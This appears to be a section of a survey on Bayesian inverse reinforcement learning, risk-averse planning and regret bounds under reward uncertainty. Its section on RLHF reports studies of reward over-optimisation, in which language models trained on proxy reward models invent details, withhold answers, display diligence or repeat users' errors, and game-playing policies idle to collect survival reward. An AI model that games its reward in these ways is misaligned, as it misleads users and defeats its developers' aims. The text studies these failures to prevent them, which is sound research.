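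The classifier made the task much harder for every method. It must assign each cell to one of the three known terrains, so it can label lava as a target before the robot begins to plan. The inference also uses these labels, which makes it harder to recover the uncertainty about lava. A learner can be uncertain only about distinctions that its features preserve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its colour values. Probably no linear function of those values would match the true reward, so a robot that considers only linear functions could be unsafe however cautious it is.

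The baseline robot in Lavaland obeys a written reward, not a mean, MAP or other reward estimated by IRL. The successful robot both inferred a posterior over rewards and planned for the worst case. The results are often cited as evidence for risk-averse planning, but they don't show how much each of these two changes contributed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reported no results for planning with the mean of their posterior. They rejected it in principle because it would ignore the uncertainty they had inferred. If the prior for lava centres on zero and the inference recovers the order of the known terrains, a robot that plans with the mean would rank lava below dirt but above grass. It might avoid lava on a map with plenty of dirt, but it would cross lava to avoid a similar stretch of grass.

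### Filling the gap

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot cautious about everything unfamiliar would avoid an unknown pot of gold as well as unknown lava. They expected that asking the designer further questions would be key to solving this problem.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) develops this idea for robots that keep meeting new features after deployment. The robot collects the environments it encounters into batches. For each batch, the method selects questions for a person about which of several reward functions produces the best behaviour in each environment. It then updates the posterior and carries it over to the next batch. The experiments used grids of 12 by 12 cells, and in some of them new features appeared with each batch.

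A new feature's posterior equals its prior until someone answers a question involving it, so the robot needs a way to behave safely until then. Liampas used a planner that penalises uncertain rewards, and compared it with one that maximises the expected reward, which the paper calls the "unsafe planner". Liampas reports that the method adapted quickly to new features. As answers accumulate, the two planners should increasingly agree because the cautious one has less uncertainty to penalise, so using the mean is most dangerous when a feature first appears.

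Questions help only when someone is available to answer them. The other option is to start with a better prior. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) presents a model of risk learned from videos of people, with a prior from a vision-language model (an AI system trained on both images and text). The model is meant to reproduce common-sense caution, such as taking more care with a glass of water near electronics than with an empty cereal box. A robot can then use it to plan paths that keep a suitable distance from each object.

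A prior of this kind could make even a risk-neutral planner avoid lava, because the prior's mean reward for lava would already be very low. It would also let the robot distinguish lava from a pot of gold, which a prior centred on zero can't do. But for an object the training videos never showed, the mean would still be the prior's mean. If the vision-language model wrongly rated that object harmless, nothing in the videos would correct the mistake.

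## Features that accompanied good behaviour without being its aim

A feature can appear in every good demonstration even though it is only a side effect of what the demonstrator wanted, or a means to it. The data then support rewarding a combination of features but don't show how much reward each should get. Lavaland's two-sensor condition had this structure, because the sensors always agreed during training. A point estimate still has to give each feature a specific weight, and a policy optimised for that estimate may collect the accompanying feature for its own sake.

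### How credit spreads between features

Suppose a person compares two runs of a cleaning robot. In the run she prefers, the robot collects 3 more pieces of dirt and its brush runs for 30 seconds longer. She cares only about the dirt. Bayesian REX, which infers rewards from ranked demonstrations, assumes that she prefers this run with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·d))

where w lists the feature weights and d = (3, 30) lists the differences in the feature totals. This probability depends only on 3 times the dirt weight plus 30 times the brush weight. Weights of 101 per piece and 0 per second give a total of 303, and so do weights of 1 and 10. The comparison can't distinguish between them, and neither can a thousand more comparisons in which brush time rises in the same proportion as dirt.

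Maximum likelihood follows the gradient of log P, which is β(1 − P)d. If both weights start at zero, they grow in the ratio 3 to 30, so the weight on a second of brushing is ten times the weight on a piece of dirt. The mean and MAP rewards have the same ratio if the prior is a zero-mean Gaussian with equal variance for every weight. All three estimates therefore give the larger weight to the feature with the larger numerical change.

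The robot can now either clean, which collects 10 pieces of dirt and takes 100 seconds of brushing, or park with its brush running for 200 seconds. If the weights are 1 per piece of dirt and 10 per second of brushing, cleaning earns 1,010 and parking earns 2,000. If they are 101 and 0, cleaning still earns 1,010 but parking earns nothing.

The outcome also depends on the units. If the designer measures brush time in minutes, d becomes (3, 0.5), and a minute of brushing is worth a sixth of a piece of dirt. Cleaning then earns about 10.3 and parking 0.6, so the robot cleans. A more dependable solution would be to have the person make one more comparison, ranking a run with idle brushing below one without it.

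When Brown and colleagues introduced Bayesian REX, they warned of policies that overfit to features "correlated with the intent of the demonstrations", such as surviving for a long time in an Atari game, which a policy can do without playing the game.

### TrashBot

In 2021 Javed and colleagues tested this problem with TrashBot, a simulated point robot that collects trash in a white area with a grey border. Whenever it picks up a piece, a new one appears somewhere in the white area. One researcher drove the robot by remote control, and the learner received three pairs of runs with the better run in each pair labelled. The researchers chose one pair to teach that collecting trash is good, another to teach that entering the grey region is bad, and a third that combined the two.

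The reward had three features: being in the grey region, being in the white region and picking up trash. Time in the white region was closely correlated with the preferences but did not make a run good. One of the preferred runs circled the trash without picking it up.

The maximum-likelihood reward gave trash a heavy weight and the white region a small positive one. The mean reward penalised the grey region but weighted each step in the white region about as heavily as a piece of trash. The risk-averse policy used the same posterior as the mean-reward policy, but its objective put 80% of the weight on the average return and 20% on the CVaR over the worst 5% of rewards. The results below are averages over 10 random seeds and 100 test episodes of 100 steps, shown with one standard deviation.

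| Method | Pieces of trash collected | Steps in the grey region |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 |
| Maximum-likelihood reward | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 |
| Risk-averse | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

The risk-averse policy collected about five times as much trash as the mean-reward policy and three times as much as the maximum-likelihood policy. Behavioural cloning also collected more than either of those two. In a separate comparison with GAIL, the risk-averse policy collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.0 steps in the grey region, more steps than the mean-reward and maximum-likelihood policies in the table. The evidence that it collects more trash is therefore stronger than the evidence that it better avoids the grey region.

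Misplaced credit explains only part of the failure. All the trash lies in the white region, so the robot can collect it without giving up any reward for being there. The best policy for either point estimate should therefore still collect trash. Javed and colleagues suggest that training on the maximum-likelihood reward stopped at a local maximum, where the robot mostly stayed in the white region and small changes to its behaviour did not increase the reward. If so, the policy failed partly because it was not optimised well enough, and better training might have helped.

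Javed and colleagues attribute the risk-averse policy's success to the many sampled rewards that gave the white region a negative weight. Under those rewards, a policy that stays in the white region without collecting trash does badly. The learner kept 20 samples, so the worst 5% was a single reward function. Its share of the training weight was 24%, compared with 4% for each of the others. For one seed, the white and trash weights had a correlation of −0.46 across the samples, so a reward with a low white weight tended to have a high trash weight. Emphasising such a reward would have strengthened the incentive to collect trash.

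This advantage may be partly accidental. If every position is either white or grey, lowering both weights equally reduces every policy's return over 100 steps by the same amount. This alone can move a reward into the worst 5%, unless the planner measures regret instead of return.

### Atari Boxing

In Atari Boxing, the game score is the number of hits a player lands minus the number it takes. Javed and colleagues recorded four games by a partly trained player and ranked them by score, which gave three pairs of neighbouring games. The features were landing a hit, taking a hit and staying away from the opponent.

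A boxer has to come close to land a hit, which also makes it easier to hit. Suppose, for example, that the four games had these totals:

| Game | Hits landed | Hits taken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Third | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Second | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Best | 14 | 12 | 2 |

A reward for landing hits and a reward for taking them would both predict this ranking, so the ranking gives no evidence that taking hits is bad.

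In the experiment, both the mean and the maximum-likelihood reward put a high weight on landing hits and did not penalise being hit. The maximum-likelihood policy averaged −15.0, meaning it took 15 more hits than it landed. The mean-reward policy scored 1.6, about the same as behavioural cloning at 1.7, and the risk-averse policy scored 23.9. Unlike in TrashBot, misplaced credit can change the best policy here, because a reward that leaves out hits taken does not discourage trading blows.

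In both games, Javed and colleagues reported the best of several risk-averse settings. That setting put 80% of the weight on the average return in TrashBot but only 30% in Boxing. A designer who has only ranked demonstrations couldn't choose the setting this way, because it requires knowing how well each policy performs the real task. Picking the best of several noisy results also tends to overstate performance. This matters little in TrashBot, where the risk-averse result had a standard deviation of only 0.5, but it could account for several points in Boxing, which had three seeds and a standard deviation of 13.5.

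### The optimizer's curse

The same overstatement affects a learner that picks the best policy according to an estimated reward. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed it in *The Optimizer's Curse* for organisations that rank options, such as investments, by estimated value. Suppose that ten options all have a true value of 0, and that their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54, so whoever picks that option will find it 1.54 worse than estimated, on average. The average shortfall is 0.85 with three options and 0.56 with two.

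*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that the average disappointment can't be negative if the estimates are unbiased. The proof compares the chosen option with the one that is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high, since that is why it was chosen, and its true value is at most as high. So its estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate does. This excess averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the chosen one.

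The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, because errors are then less likely to determine the choice. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader pointed out an error in the simulation. Positively correlated errors also reduce the effect, since they raise or lower all the estimates together.

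With a linear reward, the error in a policy's estimated return is μ·(ŵ − w), where μ is the policy's feature counts, ŵ the estimated weights and w the true ones. An optimiser chooses from an enormous number of policies, but similar policies have similar errors. Counting policies therefore exaggerates how much the chosen policy's return is overestimated, and the number of features is a better guide. Suppose the true weights of k features are all zero, their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and μ can be any vector of length 1. The policy that looks best then has feature counts proportional to the errors, and its return is overestimated by about √k, or about 10 for 100 features. A weaker optimiser would exploit only some of these errors, so the overestimate would be smaller.

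### Why a correct mean avoids the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine the estimates with a prior and rank the options by their posterior means. Let vᵢ be the true value of option i, and let mᵢ = E[vᵢ | D] be its posterior mean given the data D. The planner chooses the option i* with the highest posterior mean. That choice depends only on D, so

E[vᵢ* | D] = mᵢ*

On average, the chosen option is worth exactly what the planner predicted, however many options there are. An unbiased estimate, by contrast, is right on average over all the data that a given true value might have produced, but choosing the highest estimate favours data that made the estimate too high.

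Suppose the ten options' true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors are as before. The highest estimate now averages 2.18. Because the true values and the errors have the same variance, each option's posterior mean is half its estimate. For the chosen option, the posterior mean and the true value both average 1.09.

When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can change the choice. An estimate of 3 whose error has a variance of 4 has a posterior mean of 0.6, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has a posterior mean of 1.2. Ranking by the raw estimates selects the first option, which is worse because its posterior mean is lower.

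A policy's return under the mean reward is the posterior mean of its return, by the mean-reward theorem. So a planner with the correct mean reward will receive, on average, the return it predicts. A planner that uses the maximum-likelihood reward has no such guarantee, because maximum likelihood doesn't shrink noisy estimates towards a prior.

A MAP reward does include a prior, and if the posterior is Gaussian, the MAP reward is also the posterior mean, so it avoids the curse. If the posterior isn't Gaussian, the MAP reward can be wrong even before any selection. In the earlier example of the robot outside a room, a MAP planner would enter expecting to gain but would lose on average.

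The guarantee for the mean requires the right prior and likelihood, and Ben-Haim asks where a decision-maker would get them. For example, when brush time is measured in seconds, the cleaning robot's mean reward leads it to park. Parking is correct on average only if a second of brushing was originally as likely to matter as a piece of dirt. A designer who knew that the brush was only a means would have used a different prior. Estimating the mean from a few samples also adds random errors, which optimisation can exploit, as probably happened with the Reacher arm's unseen region.

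Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average return. The shortcut with a 5% chance of returning −64 had a mean return of −8.25, and predicting that mean exactly does not make the −64 return any less likely or harmful.

### Language models trained on a learned reward

A single learned reward is now most widely used to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The reward model normally uses the same formula as the cleaning robot example, fitted by maximum likelihood. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point, limits the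 change.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats this process as a form of IRL, but there are important differences from learning from demonstrations:

- People judge finished responses, including bad ones, whereas demonstrations show only what the demonstrator did. TrashBot is closer to RLHF in this respect.
- The reward model usually scores the response as a whole, so the inference needs no model of an environment's dynamics.
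- The network learns its own features, so nobody can read off a weight for each one.
- The KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, while an IRL planner is usually free to choose any policy.
- People can compare new responses as training proceeds. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model in this way slows the decline in quality, with smaller gains each time.

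The danger is over-optimisation, where the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann and Ishida, 2025) traces this to the problem of unfamiliar situations described in the previous section. As training changes the language model, its responses stop resembling those the reward model was trained on, so the scores become less accurate.

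Researchers usually measure over-optimisation by using a stronger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality and training a weaker "proxy" on its preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues that used this method. In that study, gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then stalled or declined.

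Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, ran a carefully controlled version in October 2026. They trained two small language models, from the Qwen and Llama families, against a proxy from each family. Both proxies learned from the same pool of preferences, but the Qwen proxy learned from fewer of them, which made the two equally accurate on held-out comparisons, at 79.8%. The gold score was the average of two larger reward models, and all scores used a common scale. Wang and colleagues then calculated the share of the rise in proxy score that the gold score didn't match:

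1 − (rise in gold score) / (rise in proxy score)

After 600 training steps, this share was between 41% and 66% for the four combinations of model and proxy. In one run it was only 7% at step 50. That run's gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed level, so almost all of the later rise in proxy score brought no improvement. Across the experiments, the gold score never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

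The average stayed level even though behaviour changed greatly. Wang and colleagues asked each model ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist.

| Model | Correct answers to factual questions | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
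| Qwen, trained on Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, trained on Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained on Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, trained on Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and the Llama proxy to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Either feature can accompany a good response without making it correct. The two reward models were equally accurate and were trained on preferences from the same pool, but they produced nearly opposite faults, much as different weights for dirt and brushing explained the same preference.

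True quality can also fall sharply. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a model to write stories using preferences from a learned judge that reasons before giving its verdict. The model's rating from a larger gold judge peaked at 803 Elo points and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, this means the gold judge would prefer the peak version's story to the later version's about 85% of the time. Judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges trained better writers in seven of eight matched settings. The gold judge is itself a learned model that agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs, so its ratings are a better estimate of readers' preferences but still an estimate.

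Errors in a reward model lead to over-optimisation only when they favour some responses over others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of adding a constant to the true reward, which makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

Aouad and colleagues connect this problem to choosing among noisy options. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and the learner sees M pairwise comparisons. If every response is a candidate for every prompt, no method can improve the average reward by more than

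σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2M)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence. Raising M from a thousand to a million increases the data limit from about 3.9σ to 5.4σ, or only 38%. Once K exceeds that limit's logarithm, further optimisation can't bring a higher guaranteed gain and risks exploiting errors instead. In experiments with a large gold reward model and proxies of three sizes, this square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

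### What ensembles of reward models fix

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately, for example from different random starting points, and used as a rough substitute for samples from a posterior. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common ways to combine the models' scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The first is risk-neutral, and the other two are risk-averse.

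Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation and outperformed single reward models. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final fine-tuning. But some kinds of over-optimisation remained because all the members made similar errors.

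Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much such similarity matters. If each of J reward models has an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the mean score's error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

For five models with independent errors, this variance is 0.2σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.6σ², and adding models cannot bring it below 0.5σ². Afrin and Shihab also give an upper bound of √(2v log n) on how much the mean score overstates the highest-scoring of n responses, excluding any error common to all the responses. If the errors are Gaussian, v is the variance above. With σ = 1 and 100 responses, the bound is 3.0 for one reward model, 1.4 for five independent ones and 2.4 for five with a correlation of 0.5.

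Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal the errors they share. If every model overrates long responses by the same amount, the scores are the same as if long responses really were that much better, and only outside evidence about quality can distinguish the two cases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the related result that, as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it converges to the one for the ensemble's mean reward, whether or not that mean is biased. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance doesn't remove a shared error either. The risk-averse TrashBot policy could hedge against the white region only because some of its sampled rewards gave that region a negative weight.

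The two proxies that Wang and colleagues trained had some errors that differed and some that they shared. They had opposite preferences about invented details, which averaging might offset. But both gave about the same score to a response that repeated a user's wrong suggestion as to one that didn't, while the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for the response that repeated it. An average of the two proxies would also score these responses about the same.

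## Measuring how risky a learned policy is

A designer who has planned a policy using a point estimate of the reward can still use the posterior to check it. The designer samples many reward functions from the posterior, calculates how well the policy does under each, and examines the bad cases. This works for any policy, including one written by hand.

The designer can miss a danger by checking too low a quantile. For example, the delivery vehicle's shortcut has a 5% chance of being 54 worse than the road and is otherwise better, so the 95% quantile of its regret is 0 but the 99% quantile is 54.

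### A bound on regret

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior with a version of PolicyWalk, keeping the absolute values of each candidate's feature weights at a total of 1.
2. For each sampled reward, subtract the policy's expected return from the optimal policy's. The difference is the policy's regret.
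3. Sort the regrets from smallest to largest and find a high quantile, such as 95%. This is the VaR of the regret. It is a high quantile because a high regret is bad, whereas the VaR of a return is a low one.
4. Move a few places further up the list, to allow for the limited number of samples.

The first step fixes the scale of the rewards so that a bound on regret is meaningful. The second step adds little computation because PolicyWalk must already find the optimal policy for each candidate reward.

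The fourth step relies on order statistics, which describe where the values in a sorted sample are likely to fall. Each sampled regret has a 95% chance of lying below the true 95% quantile, so the number of samples below it follows a binomial distribution. With N samples and a quantile α, the entry at position

k = ⌈Nα + 1.645 √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

is at least as large as the true quantile with about 95% confidence. Brown and Niekum ran their sampler for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th, which leaves 495 samples. The uncorrected estimate of the 95% quantile is the 471st smallest regret, and the corrected bound is the 478th. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest regret doesn't give 95% confidence.

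The quantile accounts for uncertainty about the reward, and the confidence level accounts for sampling error. Running the sampler for longer reduces only the sampling error. Neither percentage accounts for the possibility that the posterior itself is wrong.

### How tight the bound is

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight types of terrain and a 30% chance that a move would slip sideways. They compared it with Syed and Schapire's 2008 bound, which depends on how precisely the demonstrations determine the demonstrator's feature counts. To make the comparison fair, they applied both bounds to policies from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

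| Demonstrations | Bound from the posterior (95% quantile) | Bound from feature counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The feature-count bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to bound the regret at 0.94, which the posterior bound does after one demonstration. No policy in these grids can have a regret above 10, because rewards differ by at most 1 between cells and γ is 0.9. The feature-count bound is therefore uninformative with fewer than about 200 demonstrations. The posterior bound exceeded the true regret in 98% of cases.

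Brown and Niekum's bound improves on Syed and Schapire's by making extra assumptions. Syed and Schapire's bound requires no prior and no model of the demonstrator's mistakes, so it holds for every reward that is linear in the features, however implausible. Brown and Niekum's bound gives more weight to rewards that explain the demonstrated actions, and is valid only if the posterior over rewards is correct.

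A driving simulation shows why plausibility matters. The learner saw one 100-step demonstration in which the car changed lanes at random but avoided collisions and stayed on the road. Brown and Niekum then evaluated three policies using both their bound and the largest gap between each policy's feature counts and the demonstrator's.

| Policy | Collisions | Largest gap in feature counts | Bound from the posterior (95% quantile) |
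|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

Feature counts make the safe policy look worst because it spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did, while collisions are too rare to produce as large a gap. The posterior also reflects what the demonstrator did when a car was ahead, so it ranks all three policies correctly, although the first two bounds are close.

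### Lowering the bound

The same calculation can improve a policy. Brown and Niekum built a small navigation task with white and red cells and a goal in the centre. One demonstration from one starting cell showed that red was worse than white, but not by how much. The maximum-likelihood reward made red only slightly worse, so the policy based on it crossed red cells on the way to the goal from a second starting cell.

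Brown and Niekum then changed this policy one state at a time, always choosing the change that most reduced the 99% quantile of its regret, until no single change reduced it further. The final policy went around the red cells, which would lose a little if red were almost as good as white but avoid a large loss if red were much worse.

The task had no true reward, so the experiment can't show which policy was better in practice. It does show that the posterior contained signs of risk that were missing from the maximum-likelihood reward. Changing one state at a time may also miss improvements that require changing several states together.

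### Checking policies that play from pixels

Brown and Niekum's method requires an optimal policy for every sampled reward, which is practical on a small grid but not in a video game. Brown and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a single sample would take more than ten hours of training on Atari. Their alternative, Bayesian REX, produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

It first trains a neural network to summarise the screen as 64 numbers. The training tasks include predicting which action connects two screens, predicting what comes next, estimating the time between two screens, reconstructing the image and predicting which demonstration ranks higher. Using several tasks reduces the risk that the network learns only what separates a handful of ranked demonstrations. The network then stays fixed, and the reward is a weighted sum of its 64 outputs. These weights form the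 network's last layer and are the only part that remains uncertain.

Because Bayesian REX learns from ranked demonstrations, the program only needs to sum the 64 features over each of the 12 demonstrations once. After that, scoring a candidate reward takes 12 dot products. Checking a policy also takes little computation once the program has averaged the policy's feature totals over 100 episodes.

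This shortcut relies on a point estimate of the network's features, so if these omit something important, every sampled reward omits it too. The check also uses the 5% quantile of the return instead of regret, because regret would again require an optimal policy for each reward. Returns are harder to compare across episodes of different lengths, because adding a small constant to the reward at every step favours longer episodes.

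Brown and colleagues checked four partly trained players and a policy that did nothing. The table shows the best of the four players and, for Breakout, the policy trained on the MAP reward.

| Game | Policy | Predicted mean return | Predicted return at the 5% quantile | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best player | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |
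| Breakout | Best player | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 1,021 |
| Breakout | MAP policy | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 | 8,780 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Seaquest | Best player | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 | 2,265 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 | 99,994 |

In Beam Rider, an idle policy scores well on the mean but poorly on the 5% quantile. The two figures differ by about 1,660, which is less than 0.02 for each step the policy survived.

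The check failed in Seaquest, where doing nothing looked more than 30 times as good as the best player even at the 5% quantile. The demonstrations contained no long, idle episodes, and the prior probably favoured long survival because it excluded any reward under which the worst demonstration had a negative return. The check gave a false alarm in Breakout, where the MAP policy scored almost ten times as much as the best player but looked much riskier than doing nothing. Brown and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations, with a best score of 32, were consistent with only the lower bricks being worth hitting.

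A little more feedback corrected both errors. In Seaquest, adding one idle segment of 3,000 steps, ranked below the other demonstrations, lowered the predicted mean for doing nothing to −321.7. In Breakout, adding one episode of each suspicious policy to the ranking raised the MAP policy's 5% quantile to 289.1 and lowered the idle policy's to −13.5. So when a policy scores poorly, it is better to have someone look at its behaviour than to treat the score as final. In Seaquest, however, the idle policy's quantile did not look suspicious, so a designer would have had to notice the policy in some other way.

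Comparing episodes of equal length also helps. In Space Invaders, a person who hid behind a barrier and scored nothing had a higher predicted return than one who scored 315 points by shooting at two columns of aliens. When Brown and colleagues counted only the first 600 steps of each episode, the player who scored 315 had the higher predicted return.

### Choosing the next demonstration

A robot can also use the regret bound to decide where to ask for help. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) calculates the bound for the MAP reward's optimal policy, separately for each possible starting state. The robot asks what to do in the state with the highest bound, updates the posterior and repeats until every state's bound is below a chosen threshold.

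This differs from asking where the robot is least sure what to do. In one example, every route from the right-hand side of a grid crosses blue cells of unknown value. The earlier method asked about that side twice, because the best action there remained uncertain. The regret-based method asked about it only once, because a policy that must cross blue loses little compared with the best alternative, which must cross blue too. It then asked about a yellow cell that the robot could avoid.

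In a grid with few informative states, random questions took an average of 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. The researchers designed that test to make random questions uninformative, and the advantage was much smaller on grids where most states were informative. A competing method, which selects questions by how much they should reveal about the reward, learned more from each question but took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds.

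A threshold in raw reward units is hard to choose. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide the regret by the gap between the optimal policy and a random one:

normalised regret = (optimal return − policy's return) / (optimal return − random policy's return)

A value of 0% means the policy is optimal, and 100% means it is no better than acting at random. A user can ask for, say, 95% confidence that this value is at most 10%. Trinh and colleagues also replaced the approximate formula for k with exact binomial probabilities. On grids of 25 cells, the bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations and was almost always above the true regret.

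Ten nearly identical demonstrations can leave the policy unchanged while revealing nothing about the rest of the environment. A simpler rule, which stops when new demonstrations no longer change the policy, would stop in that case. The regret bound stays high, so the robot keeps requesting demonstrations.

### Whether the posterior deserves trust

A posterior that is too narrow makes a policy look safer than it is. A calibration test can detect this by checking whether the posterior's 90% intervals contain the true reward 90% of the time. In 2026 Bajgar and colleagues used this test to compare ValueWalk with two faster approximations, their own QVIRL and the older AVRIL. They ran it on the same 100 gridworlds in which they compared mean-reward and CVaR planning, and gave the learner five demonstrations of up to five steps each.

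| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | Distance from ValueWalk's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | 0 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | 0.49 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | 1.70 |

AVRIL's intervals missed the true reward almost half the time, even though the researchers had tuned its main setting on separate gridworlds. They missed so often because AVRIL estimates a single set of optimal action values and ties its reward posterior to them, which leaves out most of the uncertainty about which policy is optimal. QVIRL instead estimates a distribution over the action values and derives the rewards from it.

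The effect on a risk estimate can be large. Suppose a policy's predicted return has Gaussian errors and is right on average, but its 90% interval contains the true return only 52% of the time. The reported standard deviation is then about 43% of what it should be. The true return falls below the reported 5% quantile 24% of the time and below the reported 1% quantile 16% of the time, so choosing a more extreme quantile does little to correct the error.

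Overconfidence also affects which questions a robot asks. In the same gridworlds, active learning with AVRIL stopped improving after about ten questions, while QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already rejected AVRIL's uncertainty estimates as too unreliable for this purpose, but QVIRL's developers co-wrote it, so the two findings are not independent.

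The good results for ValueWalk and QVIRL show that they calculate accurately, but not that their answers would be right for a real demonstrator. Bajgar and colleagues drew the true rewards from the learner's prior and generated the demonstrations with the same β that the learner assumed. Under those conditions, an exact posterior and the prior are both calibrated by definition, so a method that ignored the demonstrations would also score about 90%. We need the distance in the last column to show that QVIRL learned roughly what it should have.

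The test also examines one reward at a time, but a policy's risk depends on how rewards vary together and on the tail of the distribution. Policies that maximised CVaR using QVIRL's posterior did worse in bad cases than those using ValueWalk's, so QVIRL seems weaker in these respects.

For networks that play from pixels, there is no exact posterior to compare against, but Brown and colleagues tried two common substitutes for Bayesian REX. The first randomly switches off parts of the network to vary its predictions. In Breakout, it gave doing nothing a 5% quantile of 3,912 and the best partly trained player one of 28.5. The second, an ensemble of five networks, gave the best Beam Rider player a lower 5% quantile than the worst player, although the best player's true score was nearly six times as high.

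### What a wrong rationality coefficient does

An accurate sampler can still produce an overconfident posterior if β is too high. Suppose crossing red cells is equally likely to be 1 better or 1 worse than a detour, and the demonstrator crosses once by mistake. The posterior probability that crossing is worse is then 1/(1 + e^β). At β = 1 this is 27%, so the 95% quantile of the regret from crossing is 1. At β = 5 it is 0.7%, so even the 99% quantile is 0, although crossing is actually worse.

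Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove a general version of this. Once the demonstrator makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the demonstrator never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations for any β. They therefore recommend underestimating β rather than overestimating it.

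Brown and Niekum found the same asymmetry in their regret bound. When the demonstrator had a 20% chance of acting at random at each step, the bound was reliable for β above 1 and up to 10, but at 50 it was often below the true regret. Values between 25 and 500 were common in earlier work with expert demonstrators. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL with mismatched values of β and also found that slightly underestimating β was safer than overestimating it.

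With a low β, the posterior stays closer to the prior, so the bound is looser and the robot requests demonstrations it doesn't need.

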